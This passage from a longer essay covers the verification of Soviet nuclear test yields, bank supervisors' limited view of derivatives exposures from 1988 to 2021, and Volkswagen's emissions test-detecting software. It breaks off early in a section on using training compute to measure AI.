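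Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh found that five Soviet explosions averaged about 175 kilotons. They suspected small errors in the formula or unusual rock rather than cheating. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues, whose results the Office of Technology Assessment printed, used a correction of only 0.35, which should have given larger yields. Instead, the six largest explosions in their results, all in Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986, averaged 153 kilotons from P-waves alone and 150 with surface waves included. The two teams must therefore also have used different magnitudes or formulas. Their results differed too much to establish whether a given test was 150 or 175 kilotons, but both were far below the estimates that had prompted the first American protests.

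The government also pointed out that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan rose from magnitude 5.8 to 6.2 about two years after the limit took effect, which suggested that the Soviets had first obeyed it and then started breaking it. But the Soviets may have begun well below the limit, or moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from the Arctic. The Office considered a comparison with American tests more informative. With a correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests came out above 150 kilotons, as did about the same number of American tests. An observer should expect some estimates above the limit from a country that often tests close to it.

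### Uncertainty as an accusation

American officials described their seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore really be 300. This was possible but unlikely, because only about one 300-kiloton explosion in 40 would measure 150 or less. If the errors were independent, the chance of two in a row doing so would be one in 1,600, so a government planning a series of illegal tests of that size could not expect them all to measure 150 or less.

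The site bias was more serious because it pushed every estimate in the same direction. More measurements of the same kind would not reduce it, but calibration with explosions of known yield would. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that combining P-waves with other kinds of wave would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5, and that calibrating the Soviet site would reduce it further, to 1.3.

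In June 1988 the director of the arms control agency told Congress that the United States considered Soviet violations likely because it could not yet verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviets were complying. But the lack of a precise measurement is not evidence of a violation, and weapons scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had found that the Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

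Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban in the Reagan and Bush administrations exaggerated the uncertainty to delay one. They were not neutral, since Van der Vink had directed the Office's study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had helped American scientists set up seismic stations near the Soviet site. But an account by a former Pentagon official responsible for arms control policy, written after he left the Reagan administration in 1988, supports their argument. He was writing about CORRTEX, the measuring system that President Reagan wanted to add to the treaty. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the speed at which the shock wave crushes the cable gives the yield. The system works only if the host country announces the test and lets foreigners in, so it cannot find secret explosions. According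 to the official, some of his colleagues liked this limitation because time spent on CORRTEX could not be spent on a complete ban.

### The joint explosions of 1988

In 1988 the two governments each measured an explosion at the other's test site in a joint experiment. CORRTEX measured the American test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency reported that distant Soviet seismographs had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. American officials said that the test had clearly been below the limit. They may well have been right, since errors of that size were normal for CORRTEX, but they had been less willing to allow for such errors in Soviet tests.

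The experiment gave the American government an independently measured yield for a Soviet explosion, which it could use to check its formula. The government would not publish the figure, even though the Soviet Union had agreed to its release, so outside seismologists could not use it. In 1989 a Soviet journal printed the yields of many earlier tests. A seismic array in Norway had measured suitable waves from four of the more recent ones, and all four measurements fitted the published yields to within a factor of 1.3. Four explosions are a small sample, and the yields came from the Soviets themselves, but the result matched what the Office of Technology Assessment had expected from a calibrated site.

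In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling the violations likely and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The two sides finished new rules for checking each other's tests, and the Senate unanimously consented to ratification on 25 September.

### Whether the negotiators were too pessimistic

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the United Nations adopted in 1996, included a monitoring system about the size of the one proposed in Geneva. The treaty's system has 170 seismic stations, of which 50 send data continuously and 120 send it on request. It also has networks that monitor radioactive material and sound in the air and oceans. Richards and Zavales expected the 50 main stations to detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. If the Nevada formula holds for such small explosions, that magnitude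 corresponds to a yield of about 0.15 kilotons.

They conclude that monitoring was far better than the early negotiators had been told, and that the Geneva network would have performed about ten times better than the United States required in 1963. The detection figures support this. In 1959 Romney told Congress that the world had about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but the later figure was 7,500. He thought the Geneva network would be reliable only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, while later seismologists reached 3 to 3.5 with a sparser network. He also expected 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China to be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s the number was about zero.

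The case is weaker for identification. The negotiators were right to doubt the Geneva network, because its method of telling explosions from earthquakes did not work. Its stations might have recorded the waves that seismologists needed, but in 1960 nobody knew how to compare them. The claim of a tenfold improvement partly depends on reading the proposed network's records with later knowledge.

Seismologists gained much of that knowledge, including the best evidence, by recording the underground explosions that a complete ban would have prevented. This is the difficulty Collingridge described. But a ban would not have stopped all learning. The Berkner panel had recommended a programme of chemical explosions, and the Soviet one in Kirgizia gave a correct hint about site bias in 1960. A few nuclear explosions under international supervision could have supplied more evidence, though the two sides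 never agreed on how to stop such tests from helping weapons designers.

Evasion was the hardest problem to settle by measurement. Building a cavity for decoupling proved more difficult than Latter's theory suggested. In 1962 the Vela programme planned one for a test of only 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million, and by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1988 that virtually all experts thought seismologists could monitor explosions above 10 kilotons well, even if a country tried to hide them. Below one or two kilotons, there were more ways to hide a test and more earthquakes and industrial blasts to confuse it with. Although seismologists could estimate the chance of missing such a test, governments still had to decide how much missing one would matter.

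## How bank supervisors lost track of derivatives, 1988 to 2012

In 1988 supervisors from the main financial centres, meeting as the Basel Committee, agreed on a common minimum for bank capital, the money from a bank's owners that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel accord required capital of at least 8 percent of a bank's assets, after weighting each asset for the risk that the borrower would not repay. A loan to a company counted in full, a mortgage at half its value, and a loan to another bank at a fifth. Supervisors could now compare banks in different countries, mostly from their balance sheets. Over the next twenty years, banks and other firms moved much of their risk into derivatives, which were hard to assess from a balance sheet.

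A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. An airline and a bank might agree today on a price for next year's fuel. If fuel rises above that price, the bank owes the airline the difference, and if it falls below, the airline owes the bank. Neither side pays anything at the start, so both record the contract as worth about zero, even though one may later owe the other a great deal. Many derivatives are over-the-counter contracts, which the two sides agree privately instead of trading on an exchange.

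A credit default swap works much like insurance on a loan or bond. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. But the buyer does not have to own the bond. Many contracts require the seller to hand over collateral, usually cash, if the bond loses value or the seller's own credit rating falls. A seller can therefore run out of money before any bond defaults.

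### Totals without names

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, first surveyed derivatives in April 1995. FX Markets' *FX Contracts Dominate Trading BIS Derivatives Report Shows* gives the total as $47.5 trillion in notional value, the sum on which the parties calculate their payments. Notional value greatly overstates what the parties could lose, because two firms that swap interest payments on $100 million never exchange the $100 million itself. The survey also put the contracts' gross market value, roughly what it would cost to replace them at current prices, at about $2.2 trillion.

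BIS's *The global OTC derivatives market at end-June 1998* gave the notional total as $70 trillion. That was 47 percent more than in 1995, or about 130 percent more after adjusting for exchange rates and a change in how banks reported. By June 2008 the total was $672.6 trillion.

These totals did not show who owed money to whom. Suppose firm A uses swaps to insure firm B for $10 billion on a bond, and B insures firm C for $10 billion on the same bond. The survey total is $20 billion, but other arrangements with quite different risks would give the same total.

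| Who insures whom | Total reported | What happens if the bond defaults and A cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| A insures B, and B insures C | $20 billion | B owes C $10 billion and receives nothing from A |
| A insures B, and D insures C | $20 billion | B goes without $10 billion, and D pays C |
| A insures both B and C | $20 billion | B and C each go without $10 billion |

In the first arrangement, B seems to have no risk, because it is due to receive as much as it must pay. But if A fails, B may fail too, and C would then lose its insurance. C knows about its contract with B but not that B depends on A. A supervisor who has only the total cannot see this chain.

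Banks had a warning of this in September 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. The fund had built up derivatives with a notional value of $1.25 trillion on less than $5 billion of capital, according to Born (2011) in *Deregulation*. Each bank knew its own contracts with the fund but little about the rest. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared for the financial system and organised a rescue by fourteen of the firms that had traded with the fund.

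### Value at risk

The 1988 accord made a rough allowance for the risk that the other party to a derivative would not pay, but not for losses from changes in market prices. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) set out a new capital charge for these losses. A bank could calculate the charge with a standard method or its own model (Basel Committee, December 1996). American regulators went further, requiring any bank with significant market risk to use its own model (Federal Register, *Risk-Based Capital Standards*, 1996).

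The models calculated value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $2 million at 99 percent confidence, it should lose more than $2 million on about one trading day in a hundred.

Suppose a bank owns $100 million of shares whose daily price changes have a standard deviation, or volatility, of 1 percent. One standard deviation is then $1 million. If price changes follow the normal distribution, losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations on 1 percent of days, so the value at risk is about $2.3 million. If volatility halves, the bank can own twice as many shares with the same value at risk.

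| | Shares owned | Daily volatility | One-day value at risk | Loss if prices fall 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $100 million | 1% | $2.3 million | $10 million |
| In a calm market | $200 million | 0.5% | $2.3 million | $20 million |
| When volatility returns | $200 million | 1% | $4.7 million | $20 million |

While the market is calm, the bank's measured risk has not changed, even though it could lose twice as much in a crash. When volatility returns, its value at risk doubles, and it may have to sell shares at the same time as other banks. Their sales push prices down further and make them more volatile.

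The Committee added safeguards against errors in the models. It based the charge on possible losses over ten days and multiplied the result by at least three. Supervisors also compared each model with a year of actual results and could raise the multiplier if large losses came too often. These safeguards helped when a model was wrong on ordinary days. But the multiplier did not stop a bank from doubling its position when volatility halved, and even a poor model could pass the test in a quiet year.

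Value at risk also does not measure how large the rarest losses are. If a bank has insured a $100 million bond and the chance of default tomorrow is one in a thousand, the payout falls outside the 99 percent of outcomes that the measure covers. It is hard to say how much this omission contributed to the risks banks took before 2008, since low interest rates and rising house prices also encouraged them to borrow and lend.

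### Leaving the measurement to others

Supervisors had good reason to use the banks' models, because the banks knew their own positions and employed people who could value them, while a standard formula fitted complicated portfolios badly. But a bank could hold less capital if its model gave a lower estimate of risk. Supervisors could question the model, though they depended on the bank for much of what they knew about it.

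Supervisors relied on credit rating agencies in a similar way. The firms that issued securities paid the agencies to rate them. Under American rules from 2001, a bank needed $4 of capital for each $100 of ordinary mortgages it held, but only $1.60 for each $100 of top-rated securities made from similar mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009, concluded that banks and rating agencies had too often let mathematical models replace judgement.

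Credit ratings also reassured supervisors. The insurer American International Group (AIG) lent out its insurance subsidiaries' securities and invested the cash it received as collateral. In 2006, New York's insurance regulator discovered that AIG was putting this cash into mortgage securities. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *June Oversight Report* (2010), the regulator did not object, because the mortgage securities had the highest rating.

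AIG also sold credit default swaps through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. European banks bought them partly to reduce the capital they had to hold. Under the 1988 accord, a bank needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan to a company, but only $1.6 million if another bank guaranteed the loan. Swaps could reduce the requirement in a similar way. A bank that bought them for this purpose improved its capital ratio but depended on AIG being able to pay.

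This moved risk from banks to a firm outside the reporting requirements for both banking and insurance. In 2000 Congress had removed over-the-counter derivatives from the authority of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures. The states could not regulate AIG's swaps either, although Insurance Journal (2011) notes that they resembled insurance. AIG set up the subsidiary in London and chose the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency for savings banks, as its federal supervisor, which it could do because it owned a savings bank.

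### What officials did not know in September 2008

In August 2008, Federal Reserve officials began planning for the possible failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008* explains that investment banks published the number of their derivative contracts, their total exposure and their estimated market value, but not the terms of the contracts or the other parties to them. Officials therefore could not work out who would lose money if Lehman failed, or when.

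Supervisors were also afraid to ask Lehman for details. Patrick Parkinson, a senior Federal Reserve economist, worried that no sensible plan was possible without more information. When New York Fed officials questioned Lehman in mid-August, the meeting caused such a stir that they had to assure the firm they were not singling it out. Some officials did not want to request the contracts that would identify Lehman's counterparties, because asking would send a "huge negative signal". On 5 September Parkinson was still preparing a formal request for data.

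The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Chronology of Selected Events Related to Lehman Brothers* (2010) records that on 9 September 2008 officials received a list of the other parties to Lehman's derivatives, showing more than 1.3 million deals. Lehman filed for bankruptcy six days later. Fleming and Sarkar, two New York Fed officials who later studied the bankruptcy, put the number at more than 900,000 contracts. The two figures may count different things, or some contracts may have ended in the days before the filing. Creditors eventually claimed about $1.2 trillion from Lehman.

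AIG had sold $79 billion of swaps on risky mortgage securities. According to Born, AIG had neither set aside reserves for these swaps nor hedged them, because it believed it would never have to pay out. In July 2007 the Office of Thrift Supervision reviewed the portfolio and concluded that the risk was too small to measure. A week later the investment bank Goldman Sachs first demanded collateral from AIG. John Reich, who had headed the agency, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue" how much AIG owed on its swaps.

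AIG's annual reports gave the total amount of swaps it had sold, but not how much collateral it would have to hand over, or how soon. On 12 September 2008, AIG told the New York Fed that it had $8 billion in cash and might have to pay $18.6 billion within a week if its rating fell. That evening a New York Fed employee reported that hedge funds were saying, "Every bank and dealer has exposure to them." Four days later the Fed lent AIG $85 billion. The Congressional Oversight Panel puts total government assistance to AIG at $182 billion.

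### Missing data or missing will

Some participants believe that the government had enough information and chose not to act. Federal auditors warned of the dangers of derivatives in 1994. In 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), chaired by Brooksley Born, asked whether over-the-counter derivatives needed more regulation. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and other regulators condemned the inquiry, and Congress stopped the CFTC from acting that October, weeks after the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management. Born was defending her own position when she wrote about the episode in 2011, and she had just served on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. But that commission's majority reached a similar conclusion, that regulators had often lacked "the political will" to use their powers or ask for more.

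AIG's history supports this view. The Office of Thrift Supervision could have read AIG's annual reports. Texas insurance regulators also told the office in November 2007 about AIG's risky investments of borrowers' collateral, but the office did not follow up.

In Lehman's case, by contrast, officials wanted the data by August 2008, but asking for it could have started the panic they were trying to prevent. They needed every dealer to have been filing routine reports for years, and they needed someone to study those reports. The law of 2000 made such reporting less likely, so an earlier lack of will helps to explain why officials lacked the data in 2008.

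Peter Wallison, a commissioner who blamed government housing policy for the crisis, said in his dissent that the commission had found no evidence that unregulated derivatives were a significant cause, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011). AIG's other losses give him some support. Between 12 and 30 September, borrowers of its securities demanded the return of about $24 billion in cash, and these demands did not directly involve swaps. But insurance regulators blamed that run on publicity about the swap subsidiary's troubles. Whatever caused the crisis, officials had only rough estimates of who would lose if AIG failed when they had to decide whether to rescue it.

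### Rebuilding the records

In September 2009 G20 leaders agreed that firms should report all over-the-counter derivatives to trade repositories, which are central databases of contracts. They also agreed that standardised contracts should go through clearing houses by the end of 2012. As Banque de France (2023) recounts, the industry had created repositories mainly to confirm and record credit derivatives. Regulators adapted them to collect data on the whole market.

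A repository needs a reliable way to identify each party. Lehman had 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries, so the name "Lehman" on a contract did not show which of them owed the money. In 2012 the G20 endorsed the Legal Entity Identifier, a unique 20-character code for each company that trades. An analyst can use it to see that B, the buyer in one contract, is also the seller in another.

A clearing house simplifies the chain by standing between the two sides of every contract. B's purchase from A and sale to C both become contracts with the clearing house and cancel out, which leaves A owing the clearing house and the clearing house owing C. If A fails, the clearing house pays C from A's collateral and then from a fund its members contribute to. It can also see A's whole position in the contracts it clears. But its failure would hurt all its members at once.

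The OTC Space's *BIS OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2020* reports that clearing houses handled 60 percent of credit default swaps by then, up from 56 percent six months earlier. Some of the rest were too unusual to clear, as many of AIG's swaps on mortgage securities probably would have been.

The repositories' data were much harder to use than the plan suggested. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, reviewed the system in November 2015. Central Banking's *FSB finds fault with derivatives trade reporting* says that almost every member country had reporting requirements by then, but that poor access, gaps and errors made the data less useful. In some countries, privacy laws let a bank leave out the other party's name, which made it impossible to reconstruct a chain of trades. Basar (2016), in *Legal Barriers Hinder Use of Trade Reporting Data*, reports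 that members had agreed to remove the remaining legal barriers by June 2018, almost ten years after Lehman failed.

Europe required both parties to report each contract from February 2014, so that regulators could check one report against the other. Markets Media describes problems matching reports held by different repositories. If two reports of the same $10 billion contract do not match, an analyst may count them as two contracts worth $20 billion. If one repository records a contract between A and B while another records a contract between B and C, neither shows that B links A to C. The Financial Stability Board therefore studied ways to combine the databases, which it considered essential for monitoring system-wide risks, according to GlobalCapital's *FSB Eyes Global Trade Repository Aggregation*.

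### Archegos

The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 tested the new arrangements. Archegos managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune. It made large bets on a few companies through total return swaps, in which a bank pays its client any gain on a share and the client pays the bank any loss, plus a fee. The banks usually bought the shares to offset their risk, so public records did not list Archegos as an owner. Its positions peaked at about $160 billion.

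When some of the shares fell, Archegos could not meet the banks' demands for cash. The banks sold the shares they held and lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. As with Long-Term Capital Management, each bank knew its own contracts but not the client's total position. American prosecutors said that Archegos had also lied to the banks about its other holdings, and a jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024.

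The repositories were little help to American regulators, because the rule requiring firms to report swaps on individual shares did not take effect until November 2021. Archegos was also exempt from registering as an investment adviser because it managed one family's money. But missing data do not fully explain Credit Suisse's loss. An inquiry for the bank found that its staff had seen Archegos exceed its risk limits for months and had not required enough collateral.

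## Diesel cars that recognised the emissions test, 1998 to 2017

Officials who approved new cars could measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, so they did not have to rely on a company's own calculations, as bank supervisors did. Every new model had to pass such a test before it went on sale, a step that Europeans call type approval and Americans call certification.

The car stood with its driven wheels on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds, known as a test cycle. The American city cycle, FTP-75, lasted about half an hour and covered 17.8 kilometres, with a top speed of 91 kilometres an hour. Instruments measured the mass of each pollutant, and dividing this by the distance gave grams per kilometre or mile. Nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and asthma, were the hardest pollutants to control in diesel cars. A common American limit was 0.07 grams of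 NOx per mile, or 0.043 grams per kilometre.

*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) explains that testing cars in a controlled laboratory makes the results repeatable and comparable. If one car drives through heavy traffic on a cold day and another on an empty road in summer, nobody can tell how much of the difference in emissions comes from the cars. But when the test cycle is fixed, the maker also knows exactly how officials will test the car. Engineers can make it clean under those conditions and give less attention to other conditions. Once computers controlled engines, engineers could program a car to run differently during the test.

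### A warning from truck engines

American regulators had already found "defeat devices" in heavy diesel engines. These let an engine pass the test and then turned off emission controls on the highway. In October 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Justice announced settlements with seven engine makers, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo. According to EPA's *Cummins Engine Company Diesel Engine Clean Air Act Settlement*, the companies paid $83.4 million in penalties and expected to spend more than $1 billion in all. They had sold 1.3 million engines with the devices, and EPA estimated that these emitted up to three times the normal level of NOx.

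Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the official test imitated stop-and-go city driving, while the extra pollution came from a fuel-saving mode at highway speeds. Margo Oge, the EPA official in charge, said the engine's computer sensed timing, speed and temperature. Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA* quotes her as saying that "NOx doubles or triples" outside test-like conditions.

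The companies denied breaking the law and said EPA had known about their designs, according to Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*. As their defence shows, it is hard to tell from emissions alone whether an engine was tuned to save fuel at speeds the test leaves out or to evade the test.

The settlements led to emissions standards for heavy engines in actual use (Kappanna, 2015, *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software*). Regulators did not extend road testing to cars. They used rollers even to check cars that had already driven 50,000 miles. Europe also had a warning in 1998, when the campaign group Transport & Environment published *Cycle Beating and the EU Test Cycle for Cars*.

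### Three cars in California

By the early 2010s the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, had driven diesel cars on European roads and found that their NOx emissions averaged four to seven times the legal limits. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted similar measurements of diesel cars sold in the United States and commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to make them. The engineers proposed options costing about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

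The team used a portable instrument that took exhaust from the tailpipe and continuously measured the NOx concentration and the gas flow. Multiplying the two gives grams per second. Adding these up over a trip and dividing by its length gives grams per kilometre, the same unit as the limit. To calibrate the instrument, the team ran it alongside the California Air Resources Board's laboratory equipment while one of the cars drove the FTP-75 cycle on rollers. The portable instrument read slightly low, measuring 0.015 grams of NOx per kilometre compared with the laboratory's 0.018.

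*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) did not name the three test cars, but *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) later identified two as Volkswagens. These two had the same 2.0-litre engine but different NOx controls. One had a trap that stores NOx and needs regular periods of fuel-rich exhaust to clear it. The other injected a urea solution into the exhaust, which turns NOx into harmless gases but means someone has to refill a tank. The third car was larger, came from another maker and also used urea.

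The team rented two of the cars and got the third from a private owner. None showed a fault code. The table gives average NOx in grams per kilometre, with the multiple of the 0.043-gram limit in brackets.

| Where the car drove | Volkswagen with trap | Volkswagen with urea | Larger car with urea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 cycle | 0.02 (0.5) | 0.02 (0.4) | Not tested |
| Los Angeles highway | 0.61 (14) | 0.34 (8) | 0.05 (1.1) |
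| Los Angeles streets | 0.99 (23) | 0.81 (19) | 0.07 (1.6) |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.51 (35) | 0.67 (16) | 0.41 (9.5) |
| San Diego streets | 1.48 (34) | 0.68 (16) | Not tested |
| San Francisco streets | Not tested | 0.82 (19) | 0.05 (1.2) |

The result from the Los Angeles streets is especially useful because that route closely followed the one on which engineers had based the American test cycle. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 45 and 50 times as much NOx there as in the laboratory. Some difference was likely, since the cars carried about 150 kilograms of equipment and the traffic was slower than the cycle, but the engines were already warm, which should have reduced NOx. Burning soot out of the particle filter also raised emissions from the Volkswagen with the trap, but at most doubled the figure for a trip.

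The larger car stayed fairly close to the emissions limit except in the hills, so urea could work well in ordinary driving. The Volkswagen with urea averaged six times the limit on a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, but it was below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour.

Thompson and colleagues suggested that the catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be saving urea so that its tank needed refilling less often. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they took the clean laboratory results as further confirmation that the Volkswagens were working as intended.

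### The admission

Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014, according to Automotive Fleet's account of a later criminal complaint. Over the following year it blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling cars for a software update. California's engineers tested updated cars in 2015 and still found too much NOx on the road. California and EPA then refused to approve the 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen explained the difference.

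In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its cars had a second set of engine settings, meant to run only during certification tests, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports. When the software detected test conditions, it turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The first official notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States.

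The laboratory had measured the exhaust accurately, but the result was a poor measure of pollution on the road. Repeating the test more carefully, or on more cars, would have produced the same wrong answer. According to the Department of Justice, Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, obstructing justice by destroying documents, and importing cars using false statements. It also agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

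### The lawful gap in Europe

Meanwhile, European carmakers had been widening another gap between laboratory and road emissions, this time of carbon dioxide (CO2) and mostly by lawful means. A car's CO2 emissions are almost directly proportional to the fuel it burns, so Tietge and colleagues compared official figures with fuel records for about 1.3 million cars. On average, new cars in 2001 emitted 8 percent more CO2 on the road than in the official test. By 2017 the gap was 39 percent, although it had stopped growing after 2015.

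Drivers who record their fuel use on the German website Spritmonitor provide the longest series. The later figures in the table come from the ICCT, which left out plug-in hybrids, so they are not exactly comparable with the earlier figures.

| Year of car | Official laboratory test | CO2 on the road above the official figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old cycle | 7% |
| 2011 | Old cycle | 24% |
| 2017 | Old cycle | 37% |
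| 2018 | Old cycle | 33% |
| 2018 | New cycle | 8% |
| 2022 | New cycle | 14% |

Europe reduced emissions much less on the road than in official tests. Average official emissions fell 30 percent, from 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 119 in 2017. Emissions on the road were on average 8 percent higher than the official figure in 2001 and 39 percent higher in 2017, so they fell only about 10 percent, from about 184 grams to about 165.

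Most of the growth in the gap came from the way makers prepared cars for the test. The test rollers simulate air and tyre resistance, using settings that makers supplied. Independent testers who measured the same resistances got higher values. Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that these settings explained more than a third of the gap, and another that permitted tolerances and other flexibilities in the laboratory explained more than half. Official figures began to fall three times as fast after Europe set binding CO2 limits in 2009, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

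This deceived buyers, who spent about €400 a year more on fuel than the official figures implied. But officials can correct for carmakers choosing the most favourable conditions the rules allow, by tightening the procedure or adding a typical percentage to the result. No standard correction works for a car programmed to detect the test and change its behaviour, because it seldom runs elsewhere the way it runs on the rollers.

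### Testing on the road

The European Commission had been working on a road test for NOx since 2007, and in January 2011 it set up a group to develop one. Under the new rules, a new model had to pass a road test with a portable instrument as well as the laboratory test. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, but the rules allowed more on the road. EUbusiness gives the original margins, and AECC's *Real Driving Emissions* gives the final one.

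| Start for new models | Start for all new cars | NOx allowed on the road | Multiple of the laboratory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | None | No limit, only monitoring | None |
| September 2017 | September 2019 | 168 mg/km | 2.1 |
| January 2020 | January 2021 | 114 mg/km (first set at 120) | 1.43 (first set at 1.5) |

A maker cannot know the exact speeds of a road test in advance, so designing a car for one particular trip is much harder. But two road tests are never quite the same, so their results are somewhat harder to compare than those from a fixed cycle. The rules therefore limit how hard the driver may accelerate and how far the car may climb, according to DieselNet's *EU*. A maker still knows those limits and could neglect emissions from driving outside them.

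The first margin gave makers time to adapt, while the second was supposed to cover errors in the portable instruments. In the West Virginia calibration, the two instruments differed by only 3 milligrams per kilometre, against a final margin of 34. But that calibration took place indoors, and an instrument is probably less accurate in a moving car.

In December 2018 the European Union's General Court annulled the margins, ruling that the Commission had exceeded its powers by relaxing the limit. The road test itself stayed in force, according to *Clean Mobility*. The Court of Justice overturned the ruling in 2022 because the cities that had brought the case lacked standing.

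The Joint Research Centre reports that diesel and petrol models approved under the new procedure emit substantially less NOx than those approved earlier. The centre helped to develop the procedure, so it has an interest in the result, and the newer cars also went on sale under much closer public scrutiny. The result is still plausible, because carmakers now had to meet an emissions limit on the road.

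Limits on CO2, by contrast, still applied only to laboratory results. A more realistic laboratory cycle replaced the old one from 2017 and at first cut the gap between official and on-road emissions to 8 percent. But carmakers could design cars to suit the new cycle too, and the gap grew again between 2018 and 2022, as official emissions fell by 7.3 percent and on-road emissions by only 2.3 percent.

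### Why a small team found it

The West Virginia team had less money than the official laboratories and used an instrument anyone could buy, but it measured how much NOx cars emitted on the road, which the laboratories had not done. ICCT wanted to know that figure, while officials were checking whether a car met the limit on the legal test cycle, and it did. EPA ran its checks at its laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and The Hill's *Watchdog* reports that the software fooled its older tests.

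EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) examined the agency's failure. Outside experts told the auditors there had been no clear red flags, according to Fox Business' *Audit*. The experts have a point, since high emissions on the road do not by themselves prove fraud, and many European diesels had them. But EPA had found similar cheating in truck engines in 1998 and had responded with rules for their emissions on the road, and a few road tests of cars would have cost it very little.

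European officials had even less reason to be surprised. In October the ICCT published road measurements from 15 diesel cars, including the three from California (ICCT, 2014). All but one of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to groups advising the Commission on its new road test. Officials knew the old test was poor, but they could write a better one for future models without finding out why existing cars were so dirty. A later European Parliament inquiry blamed weak enforcement as well as weak testing.

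Serendipity also "played a major role", according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the team's engineers, who says that the California Air Resources Board "carried the torch" afterwards. The board's laboratory showed that the same Volkswagens could pass the official test, which made their high emissions on the road puzzling. The university could publish the discrepancy, but it took regulators to make Volkswagen explain it, because the company needed their approval to sell the next year's cars.

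## Compute, benchmarks and task length as measures of AI, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made language models familiar to most politicians, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments measure AI continuously. Whittlestone worked at a research centre in Cambridge and Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They argued that AI was "not inherently illegible", because researchers and companies were already producing test scores, papers and code that officials could collect.

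Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to check systems already in use for harm, follow the progress of research, and judge how mature particular capabilities were. They also suggested tracking who controlled the main inputs: skilled people, data and computing power. Their main example was face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that the performance of several companies' commercial systems varied with people's gender and skin type. The next year the American standards institute, NIST, tested more than a hundred systems and found large disparities. These audits were occasional, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results regularly so that officials would notice changes.

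They thought officials could learn what they needed with the same access as an ordinary customer, and did not ask for company secrets. They predicted that if governments did nothing, the gap between what companies knew and what officials knew would grow, and private interests would pay for ways of measuring AI that suited them.

A face recognition system does one job, so a tester can count its mistakes. The language models that worried officials from 2023 could write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft legal letters, so counting mistakes on one job would not measure their overall capability. Officials and researchers have tried three other measures: the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, its score on a set of test tasks, and the length of task it can complete.

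### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, expressed in floating-point operations (FLOP). For each word-piece in the training text, the model does about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of word-pieces

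A model with 400 billion weights, trained on 4.2 trillion word-pieces, therefore needs 6 × 400 billion × 4.2 trillion, or about 10^25 FLOP.

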